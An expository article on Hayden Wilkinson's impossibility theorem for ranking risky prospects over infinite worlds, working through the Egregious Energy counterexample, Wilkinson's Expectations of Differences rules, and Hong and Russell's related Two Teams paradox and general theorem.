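# Wilkinson's impossibility result for ranking risky prospects over infinite worlds

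## The theorem and its proof

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that asks how to compare outcomes when the universe holds infinitely many people or other things of value. Much of the literature compares these outcomes as if agents knew which one each act would bring about. But real agents know at best the probabilities of various infinite outcomes, and have to rank their acts on that basis. In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020) proved that two natural ideas about such rankings conflict, given a weak and popular rule for comparing infinite outcomes. The first idea is to work out the expected value for each person separately and prefer the act under which those expectations are higher. The second is that an act certain to turn out better is the better act.

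Wilkinson's draft of *Infinite Aggregation and Risk* dates from June 2020. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published the final paper, Wilkinson (2022), online on 14 March 2022 and in print in its second issue of 2023, on pages 340 to 359.

### Infinite totals

Infinite worlds are a problem for aggregative theories of value, which rank outcomes by the total value they contain. The best-known is total utilitarianism, which sums the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Wilkinson notes that the widely accepted model in cosmology implies a universe of infinite volume, with infinitely many instances of every small-scale event that physics allows, including human pleasures and pains. The pleasures alone would sum to infinity, and the pleasures and pains together would have no defined sum. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, named the consequence "infinitarian paralysis". A person can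 add or remove only a finite amount of good, which does not change an infinite total, so under these theories causing a holocaust is morally equal to preventing one.

Even a one-in-a-million chance that the world is infinite makes the expected total of every available act infinite or undefined. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that the problem also affects arguments for giving priority to the far future, since those arguments rest on how much value the future could hold. Counting only what an act changes does not avoid the problem if there is any chance of affecting infinitely many people, because the expected change is then undefined too. Wilkinson grants that on some inflationary models the region we can affect is finite, so the problem may not arise. Bostrom's reply to this sort of argument is that a reasonable agent gives some probability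 to current physics being wrong.

A more promising repair compares infinite outcomes directly, person by person or region by region, instead of by their totals. Several philosophers and economists have built rankings of this kind, but a ranking alone is not enough for choices under risk. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, illustrates this with three outcomes, the first better than the second and the second better than the third. Whether an agent should choose the second for sure or an even chance of the first or the third depends on how much better the first is than the second and how much worse the third is, which a ranking does not show.

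### Worlds, lotteries and Additivity

Wilkinson represents a complete outcome, or *world*, as a set of *locations*, each with a real number that is its *local value* in that world. A location is whatever has value and can be matched from one world to another. It could be a person, a stage in a person's life, or a position in space and time, and Wilkinson stays neutral on which. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over worlds, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives one world probability 1.

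Suppose an agent can save one person from a painful death or save five others, while infinitely many bystanders have value 1 either way.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save five | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Save one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences sum to 4, which is a good reason to think that saving five is better. *Additivity* generalises this reasoning to any two worlds with the same locations. We subtract the second world's value from the first's at each location and add up the differences. If the sum is positive, the first world is better, and if it is zero, the two are equally good. The sum must be *unconditional*, meaning that it has the same value, finite or infinite, in whatever order we add the terms. Many infinite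 sums are not. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … comes to about 0.69 in that order, but to 0 if four negative terms follow each positive one. When the sum of the differences depends on the order in this way, Additivity does not rank the two worlds.

For the rule's credentials Wilkinson relies on Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, who derive it, for any transitive ranking, from three simpler principles:

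- *Pareto over locations*: a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good, and strictly better if it has more value at some location.
- *Separability of Value*: adding the same local values to both worlds never changes how they compare.
- *Finite Sum*: if both worlds have finite totals, the one with the greater total is at least as good.

One proof starts with Separability, which lets us compare two worlds by comparing the pattern of their differences with a world of zeros. If the differences have a finite sum of zero or more, the pattern is at least as good as the zeros by Finite Sum. If they sum to plus infinity, we can replace enough of the positive differences with zeros to leave a finite positive sum. The trimmed pattern is at least as good as the zeros by Finite Sum, and the full pattern is at least as good as the trimmed one by Pareto.

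### Local Expectations

Suppose one option yields the world (1, 0, 1, 0, …) for certain, and the other is a coin toss between a world with 2 at every location and a world with 0 at every location. By Additivity, the world of 2s is better than (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is better than the world of 0s. This ranking does not settle the choice between the options, and because both differences in value are infinite, there are no finite numbers to average.

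*Local Expectations* avoids the obstacle by first taking the expected value at each location, which gives an "expected world" for each lottery, and then comparing these worlds. One lottery is at least as good as another if its expected world is at least as good as the other's. Under the coin toss, every location has an even chance of 2 or 0, so the expected world has value 1 everywhere. That world is better than (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by Pareto alone, so the coin toss is the better option.

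Wilkinson attributes the approach, approximately, to three authors. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, states a condition under which one lottery is strictly better than another when the differences in expected local value have an absolutely convergent, positive sum. The condition never ranks two lotteries as equally good, and it gives no ranking when the sum is infinite. It does cover lotteries in which different people exist, but this requires assigning a value to not existing. According to Meacham, Arntzenius mentions this condition only briefly. Arntzenius's main proposal compares the expected value inside a finite region of spacetime as the region grows.

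Bostrom describes, without explicitly endorsing it, a scheme built on the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that includes infinitely large ones. A world's total is the sequence of its running subtotals. The world (1, 1, 1, …) gets the total (1, 2, 3, …), which Bostrom writes as ω, and (1, 3, 1, 1, …) gets ω + 2. Each total is multiplied by its probability in the ordinary way. A gamble that gives ω with probability *p* and ω + 3 otherwise is better than a sure ω + 2 exactly when *p* is below 1/3. Wilkinson treats the scheme as equivalent in effect to Local Expectations because averaging the subtotals of several worlds gives the subtotals of their expected world.

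Meacham's version, Direct Difference Taking, is a rule about which acts are permissible. Its units are contributions to value, such as a moment of pleasure or the happiness of a life. An act is impermissible if there is some alternative for which the differences in expected contributions, act minus alternative, sum to less than zero in every order. A person who would exist under only one of the acts counts as 0 under the other. Meacham also assumes finitely many states of the world.

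### Egregious Energy

In Wilkinson's counterexample, humanity will last forever and must decide whether to use a new energy source. The fuel is limited, so the benefits are temporary. The technology may take a while to get working, and the longer it takes, the more people benefit once it does. It also causes pollution that fades but never disappears, and this harms everyone who comes after the fuel has run out. The same people will exist whatever humanity decides. If it doesn't use the energy source, everyone has local value 0, which is only a baseline and may represent an excellent life.

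The people are numbered in order of time and grouped into blocks that double in size, with block *k* running from person 2ᵏ to person 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Person 1 is block 0, persons 2 and 3 are block 1, and so on. Using the energy source leads to world Wᵢ with probability 1/2ⁱ, for every positive integer *i*. In Wᵢ, each person in block *i* − 1 gets 2, everyone before them gets 0, and everyone in a later block *k* gets −1/2ᵏ.

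| World | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| W₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| W₃ | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| W₄ | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected local value | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

These are the values in the draft's table. A formula in a footnote in the draft mistakenly starts the gains one block later, which changes the figures but doesn't affect the argument.

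In each world Wᵢ, 2ⁱ⁻¹ people gain a total of 2ⁱ. Each later block contains 2ᵏ people who lose 1/2ᵏ each, for a total loss of 1 per block. There are infinitely many such blocks, so the total is minus infinity, and because the gains are finite, no reordering of the terms can change that. By Additivity, every world the energy source could lead to is therefore worse than the baseline.

Each person in block *k* has a 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ chance of gaining 2 and a 1 − 1/2ᵏ chance of losing 1/2ᵏ. The expected gain is 1/2ᵏ and the expected loss is 1/2ᵏ − 1/4ᵏ, so the net expectation is +1/4ᵏ, which is positive for everyone. Person 10, for example, has a 1/16 chance of gaining 2 and a 7/8 chance of losing 1/8, for a net expectation of 1/64. Since block *k* contains 2ᵏ people, the blocks contribute 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the values in the expected world sum to 2. Local Expectations therefore favours an energy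 source that is sure to do infinite net harm.

The verdict does not depend on extreme stakes for any individual, since every local value lies between −1/2 and 2. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (2024), Hong and Russell, who went on to generalise the conflict, count this as an advantage of Wilkinson's case over their own simpler opening example, in which people must be capable of unlimited happiness. Wilkinson's case instead requires that harms can be arbitrarily small. Falling back on Arntzenius's growing regions would not help either, at least if each finite region holds finitely many people, because the expected value inside any region is a sum of positive terms and is at least 1 once the region includes person 1.

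### The contradiction

*Guaranteed Betterness* is the remaining premise: if every world that one lottery may yield is better than every world that another may yield, the first lottery is better. Wilkinson finds it undeniable, chiefly because a decision theory ought to help people to get the outcomes they care about. Theorem 1 is that no reflexive and transitive ranking of lotteries satisfies Local Expectations, Guaranteed Betterness and Additivity together. The proof takes four steps:

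1. By Additivity, each Wᵢ is worse than the baseline world.
2. By Guaranteed Betterness, the baseline for certain is therefore strictly better than the lottery over the Wᵢ.
3. By Additivity again, the expected world of that lottery is better than the baseline world.
4. By Local Expectations, the lottery is therefore at least as good as the baseline for certain.

Steps 2 and 4 cannot both be true.

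Suppose that the locations are persons, and that a prospect is better for someone whenever it gives that person a higher expected value. The energy source is then better for every person who will ever live, but anyone who keeps Guaranteed Betterness must judge it worse overall. They must therefore reject Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery better for each individual, given the risks each faces, is better overall. Hong and Russell credit Wilkinson with noting this conflict.

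An older puzzle in infinite ethics involves no risk. Suppose an endless row of people have the values …, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and everyone loses one unit. The result is the same row of values shifted by one place. The new world is worse by Pareto, but anyone who thinks that only the pattern of values matters, not who has which value, must call the two worlds equally good. Wilkinson's theorem does not involve this puzzle, because none of its premises permits swapping values between people.

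The 2020 draft has a small gap. It states Additivity only in terms of "at least as good", so that a sum of zero or more makes the first world at least as good as the second. A ranking on which all worlds are equally good, and all lotteries are equally good, satisfies Local Expectations and this version of Additivity. It also trivially satisfies Guaranteed Betterness, because no world is better than any other. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Adding the strict half of Pareto over locations, which Wilkinson accepts, repairs it. If we raise one person's value by 1 in any Wᵢ, the new world is strictly better than Wᵢ but still falls short of the baseline by an infinite amount. So the baseline is at least as good as the new world and, by transitivity, strictly better than Wᵢ. Hong and Russell avoid the gap by stating Additivity in terms of "better".

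### Rows, columns and infinitely many worlds

Multiplying the total value in each block by the probability of that block's world makes the source of the conflict easier to see.

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | … | Sum of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | … | −∞ |
| W₂ | 0 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | … | −∞ |
| W₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| W₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | −∞ |
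| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Sum of column | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … | |

Adding along the rows first gives minus infinity for every world. Adding down the columns first gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. The two methods always agree in a finite table, but in an infinite one they are guaranteed to agree if no entry is negative or if the absolute values of the entries have a finite sum. Neither condition holds here, because the gains along the diagonal add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + … and the losses also have an infinite total. The table's total therefore depends on the order of addition. Hong and Russell describe the conflict as one between "statewise" and "personwise" reasoning, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

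The conflict requires infinitely many possible worlds as well as infinitely many locations. If the list of worlds ended at W₁₀₀, with W₁₀₀ given all the probability that remains after W₉₉, everyone from block 100 onwards would face a certain loss. The expected local values would then sum to minus infinity, and by Local Expectations it would be better to leave the energy source alone. In the full lottery, there is always some later world in which the next block gains.

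Local Expectations cannot contradict Guaranteed Betterness when both lotteries have finitely many possible worlds, all with the same locations. Suppose that, by Additivity, every world of the first lottery is better than every world of the second. At each location, the difference between the two expected values is an average of the differences between pairs of worlds, one from each lottery, weighted by the product of their probabilities. For each pair, the differences sum unconditionally across locations to a positive number or to plus infinity. Since there are finitely many pairs, the differences in expected value do too, so the expected world of the first lottery is also better than that of the second.

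This affects how far the theorem counts against Meacham, whom Wilkinson names among the defenders of the refuted approach. Meacham distinguishes problems that come from infinitely many states from problems that come from infinitely many contributions to value, and assumes finitely many states in order to concentrate on the latter. Egregious Energy needs infinitely many states because there is no upper limit on how long the technology may take to start working, so it falls outside the stated scope of Direct Difference Taking. But this gives Meacham only limited protection, because Meacham insists against Arntzenius that a proposal must handle any possibility to which some possible agent gives a non-zero credence, including universes made of disconnected spacetimes. An agent who can set no limit on how long a machine will take to start working is much less unusual than one who gives credence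 to such universes.

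## Wilkinson's answer: rank lotteries by their outcomes

The theorem shows that we must reject one of its premises, but not which one. Wilkinson rejects Local Expectations and keeps Guaranteed Betterness. Wilkinson grants that some readers will have the opposite intuition, since Guaranteed Betterness can require us to turn down an option that improves every person's prospects. The paper offers these readers two arguments.

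### The case for Guaranteed Betterness

One argument is that the purpose of a decision theory is to help us get what we ultimately care about. People who apply an aggregative theory to a large population ultimately care about getting outcomes with more value overall, not about any particular person's prospects. A rule doesn't help them if it recommends an option that is certain to turn out worse. Hong and Russell agree, and think a ranking of lotteries with this flaw is "just changing the subject". The argument has less force against someone who thinks people's prospects matter in themselves, but that person doesn't care only about how much value there is.

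Wilkinson also argues that the ranking of lotteries should be based on the ranking of worlds. Whether one world is better than another depends on what they contain, not on how we rank lotteries over them. So if we replace a world in a lottery with an equally good one, the lottery should be as good as before. Local Expectations violates this in Egregious Energy. In W₁, person 1 gains 2, persons 2 and 3 lose 1 between them, and persons 4 to 7 lose another 1 between them. These amounts sum to zero, so by Additivity W₁ is as good as a world where the first seven people get 0 and everyone else loses as before. In W₂, the total gain of 4 cancels the losses of the next four blocks in the same way.

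| | Person 1 | 2–3 | 4–7 | 8–15 | 16–31 | 32–63 | 64–127 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/16 | −1/32 | −1/64 | … |
| Replacement for W₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/16 | −1/32 | −1/64 | … |
| W₂ | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | −1/16 | −1/32 | −1/64 | … |
| Replacement for W₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/64 | … |

Once we have replaced every world like this, nobody gains in any of the new ones. The first seven people have an expected value of 0, and everyone after them has a negative expected value. By Local Expectations, the new lottery is worse than the baseline, whereas the original was better. Yet each new world is exactly as good as the one it replaced and has the same probability.

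A defender of Local Expectations could reply that the replacements change who bears which risks. But such changes don't generally affect the rule's verdict. If we replace only W₁, or only the first million worlds, the expected local values still sum to 2, because each replacement moves a finite amount of value from some people to others. The verdict reverses only when we replace infinitely many worlds, even though only one of those replacements affects whichever world comes about.

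### Stochastic Dominance

Wilkinson thinks the same concern for outcomes supports a stronger principle, *Stochastic Dominance*. Under this principle, one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every world, it is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that world. It is strictly better if it is also more likely to do so for some world. Wilkinson applies the principle only when all the possible worlds of the two lotteries are comparable with one another. In such cases, it implies Guaranteed Betterness and lets us replace worlds with equally good ones. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also relies on it to replace each outcome of a lottery with an equally good one that contains different people.

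Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations* that stochastic dominance depends only on how outcomes rank, not on how far apart they are. This makes the principle suitable for infinite worlds, which may have no meaningful totals, and compatible with risk aversion. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure value of 1 and a coin toss for 3 or 0. The coin toss is more likely to yield at least 3 but less likely to yield at least 1, so neither option dominates, and a cautious agent may take the sure 1. Tarsney argues that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of the agent's choice, many options with higher expected value become dominant. Without such uncertainty, the principle seems to allow even extreme attitudes to risk. Wilkinson wants to extend risk-neutral expected value theory to infinite worlds, so stochastic dominance is not enough.

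### Expectations of Differences 1

Local Expectations averages over worlds at each location and then adds across locations. Wilkinson's first rule, *Expectations of Differences 1* (ED1), adds across locations within each world and then averages over worlds:

1. Choose one of the possible worlds of the two lotteries as a baseline.
2. For each possible world, subtract the baseline's value at every location and add up the differences.
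3. For each lottery, multiply these sums by the probabilities of the worlds and add the results.
4. If, for some choice of baseline, the first lottery's result is at least as great as the second's, the first lottery is at least as good.

Suppose one option gives even odds of (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), and the other gives a world of all 1s for certain. We can take (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) as the baseline. The world (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, …) exceeds it by 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the world of all 1s exceeds it by 2. The gamble therefore has an expected difference of ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, which beats the sure option's 2. (The draft misprints 2.5 as 4½.)

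ED1 can also handle some infinite differences. In Egregious Energy, with the world of zeros as the baseline, leaving the energy source alone scores 0. The differences in each Wᵢ sum to minus infinity, so using the energy source scores minus infinity. ED1 therefore ranks leaving it alone above using it, as Guaranteed Betterness does.

However, if we choose W₁ as the baseline instead, the world of zeros exceeds it by an infinite amount, and each Wᵢ exceeds it by 2ⁱ + *i* − 3. Weighted by their probabilities of 1/2ⁱ, these finite amounts also sum to plus infinity. If two infinite scores counted as a tie, then under ED1 the energy source would be at least as good as the world of zeros. Elsewhere in the draft, Wilkinson treats a pair of infinite scores as giving no comparison, and ED1 is acceptable only on that reading.

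### Expectations of Differences 2

Now suppose one option gives even odds of a world of all 3s and a world of all 0s, and the other gives (1, 0, 1, 0, …) for certain. Any two of these worlds differ by an infinite amount, so ED1 can't rank the options, whichever baseline we choose. But the gamble looks better, and Wilkinson's second rule, *Expectations of Differences 2* (ED2), ranks it higher.

The idea comes from a way of rewriting expected value in the finite case. If we list the possible outcomes from worst to best, the difference in expected value between lotteries A and B is the sum, over all outcomes *i*, of

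(A's probability of at least outcome *i* − B's probability of at least outcome *i*) × (value of outcome *i* − value of the next outcome down).

So we need only the gaps between successive outcomes, not the values themselves, and rough bounds on the gaps may be enough. For example, if we know only that *v* is more than 2, we can tell that even odds of *v* + 1 and 0 have a higher expected value than a sure 1.

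With infinite worlds, each gap is a pattern of local differences, which we can treat as a world and compare with other worlds. ED2 takes one gap as the unit and gives every other gap a number *k* in that unit. This number must be no larger than the gap if A has the higher probability of yielding at least the world above the gap, and no smaller if B does. We multiply each *k* by the difference in probability and add up the results. If we can choose the numbers so that the sum is zero or more, A is at least as good as B.

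In the example, the gap between all 0s and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which can serve as the unit. The gap between (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and all 3s is (2, 3, 2, 3, …). By Pareto, this gap is better than two units, (2, 0, 2, 0, …), so we can set *k* at 2.

| World | Gap to next world down | *k* | Gamble's chance of at least this | Sure option's chance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3s | (2, 3, 2, 3, …) | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
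| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −½ × 1 = −½ |

The sum is ½, so the gamble is at least as good as the sure world. (The draft prints 1 because it lists the second row's difference in probability as zero.) The gamble is strictly better, since ED2 would still rank it at least as high if we improved the sure world to (1.1, 0, 1.1, 0, …).

### What the theorems prove

Wilkinson supports the two rules with three theorems about reflexive and transitive rankings of lotteries.

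| Theorem | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stochastic Dominance, Finite Expectations, Separability of Value (for Lotteries) | ED1 |
| 3 | ED2, Additivity | ED1 |
| 4 | Stochastic Dominance, Separability of Value (for Lotteries), Independence, Extrapolated Expectations | ED2 |

The new axioms are:

- *Finite Expectations*: if two lotteries have finite expected totals, the one with the greater expected total is better, and equal totals make them equally good.
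- *Separability of Value (for Lotteries)*: adding the same local values to every world in both lotteries never changes how they compare.
- *Independence*: mixing both lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. (The draft lets the third lottery have all the weight, which would make all lotteries equally good, so we need to exclude that case.)
- *Extrapolated Expectations*: for any world better than the world of zeros, a chance *p* of that world, and zeros otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure world with *p* times its local values.

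Theorem 2 is the most secure of the three. Separability lets us subtract the baseline from every world. If the resulting lotteries have finite expected totals, we can rank them by Finite Expectations. If one of them has an infinite score, we can use Stochastic Dominance to compare it with one whose score is finite. For example, each Wᵢ in Egregious Energy is worse than a world where one person loses 1 and nothing else changes, and that world is worse than the baseline. The argument does not depend on how many outcomes the lotteries have.

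Theorem 3 has an exception, because ED2 requires each relevant world to have a next-best world below it. In Egregious Energy, each world in the infinite sequence W₁, W₂, W₃, … is better than the one before it, but all of them are worse than the world of zeros. No world comes immediately below the world of zeros, so ED2 as stated does not apply. Wilkinson claims that ED2 handles this case because it implies ED1, but the verdict has to come from ED1 or directly from Guaranteed Betterness.

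The proof of Theorem 4 relies on a lemma about lotteries whose possible worlds are all multiples of a single world, and Wilkinson proves the lemma only for finitely many outcomes. This is a serious limitation, because ED2 combined with Additivity never disagrees with Local Expectations about lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The difference between two such lotteries' expected worlds is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by the difference in probability. ED2 replaces each gap with a multiple of the unit gap, which can only make the sum less favourable to the first lottery. If the sum is still zero or more, the first lottery's expected world is at least as good as the second's. So the part of Theorem 4 that Wilkinson proves gives no reason to prefer ED2 to Local Expectations. The case for Wilkinson's approach depends on Theorem 2 and the arguments for Guaranteed Betterness.

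Extrapolated Expectations is a separate assumption that we should be risk-neutral about infinite stakes. Wilkinson says that it follows from Finite Expectations and Stochastic Dominance if the ranking of worlds obeys Additivity, but that seems wrong. Suppose we compare a coin toss between a world of all 1s and a world of all 0s with a sure world in which everyone has 1/2. Finite Expectations does not apply to infinite totals, and neither option stochastically dominates the other. Wilkinson is right that the axiom follows from Local Expectations, so supporters of that rule can't object to it.

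### Where the rules give no ranking

Both rules apply only if every possible world of both lotteries contains the same locations. If locations are persons, this excludes any choice that affects who will exist. In related principles, Tarsney and Wilkinson later relax this restriction by counting a missing location as 0.

Even when the worlds share the same locations, a tiny change in the odds can make ED2 fail. In the earlier choice between a coin toss for all 2s or all 0s and a sure (1, 0, 1, 0, …), the gap between the sure world and all 2s is (1, 2, 1, 2, …). This is at least one unit, so the sum is ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 and the coin toss is at least as good. If we lower the chance of the 2s from 0.5 to 0.49, the gap must be at least 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04 units, for the toss to remain at least as good. But subtracting 1.04 units from the gap leaves −0.04 at half the locations and 2 at the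 other half. With infinitely many of each, the sum depends on the order of the terms, so Additivity does not rank the gap against 1.04 units, and ED2 does not rank the two options.

Wilkinson has three replies. The first is that Local Expectations does no better, which is correct. The gamble's expected world has 0.98 everywhere, which is 0.02 worse than the sure world at half the locations and 0.98 better at the rest. Wilkinson admits that this is little comfort. The second is that the fault lies with Additivity, which is deliberately weak, and that a weak principle should not rank the options when the right answer is not obvious. The third is that ED2 works with almost any ranking of worlds, so we can combine it with a stronger one. For instance, if the locations have a natural order and we compare running totals, (1, 2, 1, 2, …) is better than two units, and the gamble is better by 0.49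 × 2 − 0.51 × 1 = 0.47.

The last reply requires giving up at least one of five axioms. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, consider worlds in which local values are whole numbers within some finite bounds. They prove that no ranking that satisfies all five axioms can compare more pairs of worlds than Additivity does. One axiom, Permutation Invariance, requires that rearranging people in the same way in both worlds never changes how the worlds compare. The others include Pareto and the principle that lotteries with the same expected value for every person are equally good. Rankings that use running totals violate Permutation Invariance because they depend on where people are. Wilkinson accepts a dependence on position in *Infinite Aggregation: Expanded Addition* (2021). That paper argues that a theory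 cannot hold both that more value in every region makes a world better and that more value for every person does, and that choosing the principle about persons leads to serious problems, including incomparability.

### Whether the axioms are consistent

Hong and Russell point out in a footnote that Wilkinson does not prove the principles consistent. If they were inconsistent, Theorems 2 and 4 would be worthless, because inconsistent axioms imply every rule and its opposite.

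For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, all with the same locations, the axioms are consistent. Local Expectations combined with Additivity satisfies them if we rank such lotteries only by the unconditional sum of the differences between their expected worlds. Mixing both lotteries with a third scales those differences down, and adding the same values to both leaves them unchanged. Extrapolated Expectations holds because the two options have the same expected world. Stochastic Dominance holds because moving probability from a worse world to a better one always improves the expected world. Goodman and Lederman, who also allow only finitely many outcomes, prove that essentially the same ranking satisfies their own five axioms, which overlap with Wilkinson's.

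This leaves open the case of lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, where Local Expectations violates Stochastic Dominance. No one appears to have published a proof for that case, although there are results for simpler settings. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, shows that largely orthodox principles of decision theory are consistent even when there is no limit on how good outcomes can be, but each outcome's utility there is a real number. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Stochastic Dominance is consistent with an expectations axiom when some outcomes are incomparable. The outcomes in that proof are pairs of real numbers, which correspond to worlds with two locations rather than infinitely many.

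A natural way to prove consistency would be to give every infinite world a number and rank lotteries by the expected number. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) develops the hyperreal approach that Ord suggested to Bostrom in 2004. But Ord cannot see how to apply the method to an unordered set of persons. The method also does not directly allow us to sum infinitely many infinite values, which Ord notes is a particular problem for sums over two dimensions. Egregious Energy involves such a sum, over infinitely many possible worlds with infinitely many people in each.

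## How general the conflict is, and what could be given up

Wilkinson's rules respect Guaranteed Betterness but violate Ex Ante Pareto. This is a serious drawback, because a lottery that is better for each individual is worse for no one. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) traces the appeal of such principles to the idea that the value of an outcome depends only on how well off people are in it. If two lotteries offer every possible person the same chances of the same levels of welfare, it is hard to see how welfare could make one better than the other.

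Some familiar objections to Pareto principles do not apply here. As Hong and Russell point out, Ex Ante Pareto is about what is better for people, not what they prefer, and we can use the same probabilities for everyone. It therefore avoids the objection that two people with opposite beliefs about a horse race may both want to bet their savings on it, even though a planner can reasonably doubt that the bet is good for both.

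Hong and Russell set this principle against *Statewise Dominance*, the principle that a lottery is better if it turns out better in every possible state. Statewise Dominance is stronger than Guaranteed Betterness because it compares the two lotteries' worlds only within each state.

### Two Teams

Hong and Russell's paper, published in *Noûs* in November 2024, opens with the Social St Petersburg Paradox, which concerns a hotel with infinitely many guests. Under one option, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and if this takes *k* flips, every guest gets 2ᵏ units of happiness. Under the other, guest 1 gets 2 units for certain, guest 2 gets 4, guest 3 gets 8, and so on. The gamble has infinite expected value for each guest, while the sure amounts are finite. But however many flips it takes, the sure option leaves only finitely many guests worse off and infinitely many better off by at least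 2ᵏ each, so by Additivity the sure option always turns out better.

In Hong and Russell's second case, Two Teams, each person gets either one cake or nothing, so the case needs neither unlimited happiness nor arbitrarily small harms. There are two infinite teams, Red and Blue, each made up of cohorts, with 2^(n²) people in cohort *n*. One coin flip picks a team, and further flips follow until the first heads.

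- *One Team Wins*: if the first heads comes on flip *n*, everyone in cohort *n* of the chosen team gets a cake.
- *Both Teams Can Win*: if the first heads comes on flip *n* + 1, everyone in cohort *n* of both teams gets a cake. If it comes on flip 1, nobody does.

Under the first option, a person in cohort *n* needs the right team and the right number of flips, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ. Under the second, the team doesn't matter, but the first heads must come one flip later. Both probabilities are 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the options are equally good for everyone, and by Ex Ante Pareto they are equally good overall, even though One Team Wins always results in more cakes being handed out.

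| First heads | Probability | Cakes under One Team Wins | Cakes under Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 32 |
| Flip 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |
| … | … | … | … |

The expected number of cakes is the sum of everyone's chances of getting one. If that sum were finite, equal chances would guarantee equal expected numbers, and neither option could give more cakes in every state. Here the sum is infinite for both options, so the guarantee fails. The cohorts could grow more slowly than in the example, as long as each is more than twice as large as the one before, so that one team's next cohort outnumbers both teams' current cohorts combined.

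### The general theorem

Two Teams still assumes that a cake is equally good for everyone and that only the number of cakes matters. Hong and Russell's general theorem drops these assumptions, along with numerical measures of welfare. It gives each person a baseline, which may be a good life, and uses two principles about trade-offs:

- *Interpersonal Compensation*: whatever goods a finite group of people might get, there is some way of giving goods to a finite group of other people that would be better overall. Everyone outside the group that benefits stays at the baseline.
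- *Stochastic Compensation*: if a person would get some good in one event, then for any event at least as probable, there is some good that would be at least as valuable to that person if it came in the second event instead.

The theorem is that no reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies these two principles together with Ex Ante Pareto and Statewise Dominance. The proof needs Ex Ante Pareto only in its weak form, on which a lottery at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. It uses the same coin flips as Two Teams to build two lotteries, X and Y:

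1. If the first heads comes on flip 1, X leaves everyone at the baseline. Y benefits one group if the team flip lands heads and a separate group if it lands tails. By Interpersonal Compensation, we can choose the benefits so that both outcomes are better than the baseline.
2. X instead benefits both groups if the first heads comes on flip 2. This is as probable as the event in which either group benefits under Y. By Stochastic Compensation, we can choose goods that make X at least as good as Y for every member.
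3. By Interpersonal Compensation again, we can find two new groups for Y to benefit if the first heads comes on flip 2, one for each result of the team flip, so that Y again turns out better than X.
4. We repeat steps 2 and 3 for all later flips.

Y has a better outcome in every state, so it is better by Statewise Dominance. But X is at least as good as Y for every person, so it is at least as good overall by Ex Ante Pareto.

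Many people who reject utilitarianism accept both compensation principles. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, agree that we can outweigh a benefit to some badly off people by giving at least as much to many more people who are just as badly off. Someone who thinks that no amount of television viewers' entertainment could justify an electrician's agony can also accept the principle, because it allows that only sparing other people from even greater losses could compensate for a serious loss.

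Stochastic Compensation follows if a chance of some good is always at least as valuable as a smaller chance of the same good. Risk-averse agents can accept that, and so can many people who ignore very small probabilities, since they can treat two negligible chances as equally good. Rounding small chances down to zero also creates a problem in a finite population. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance is treated as zero, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. No ticket is worth anything to its holder, so by Ex Ante Pareto the lottery is no better than giving out nothing, even though someone is certain to get a cake.

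### The conflict with finite populations

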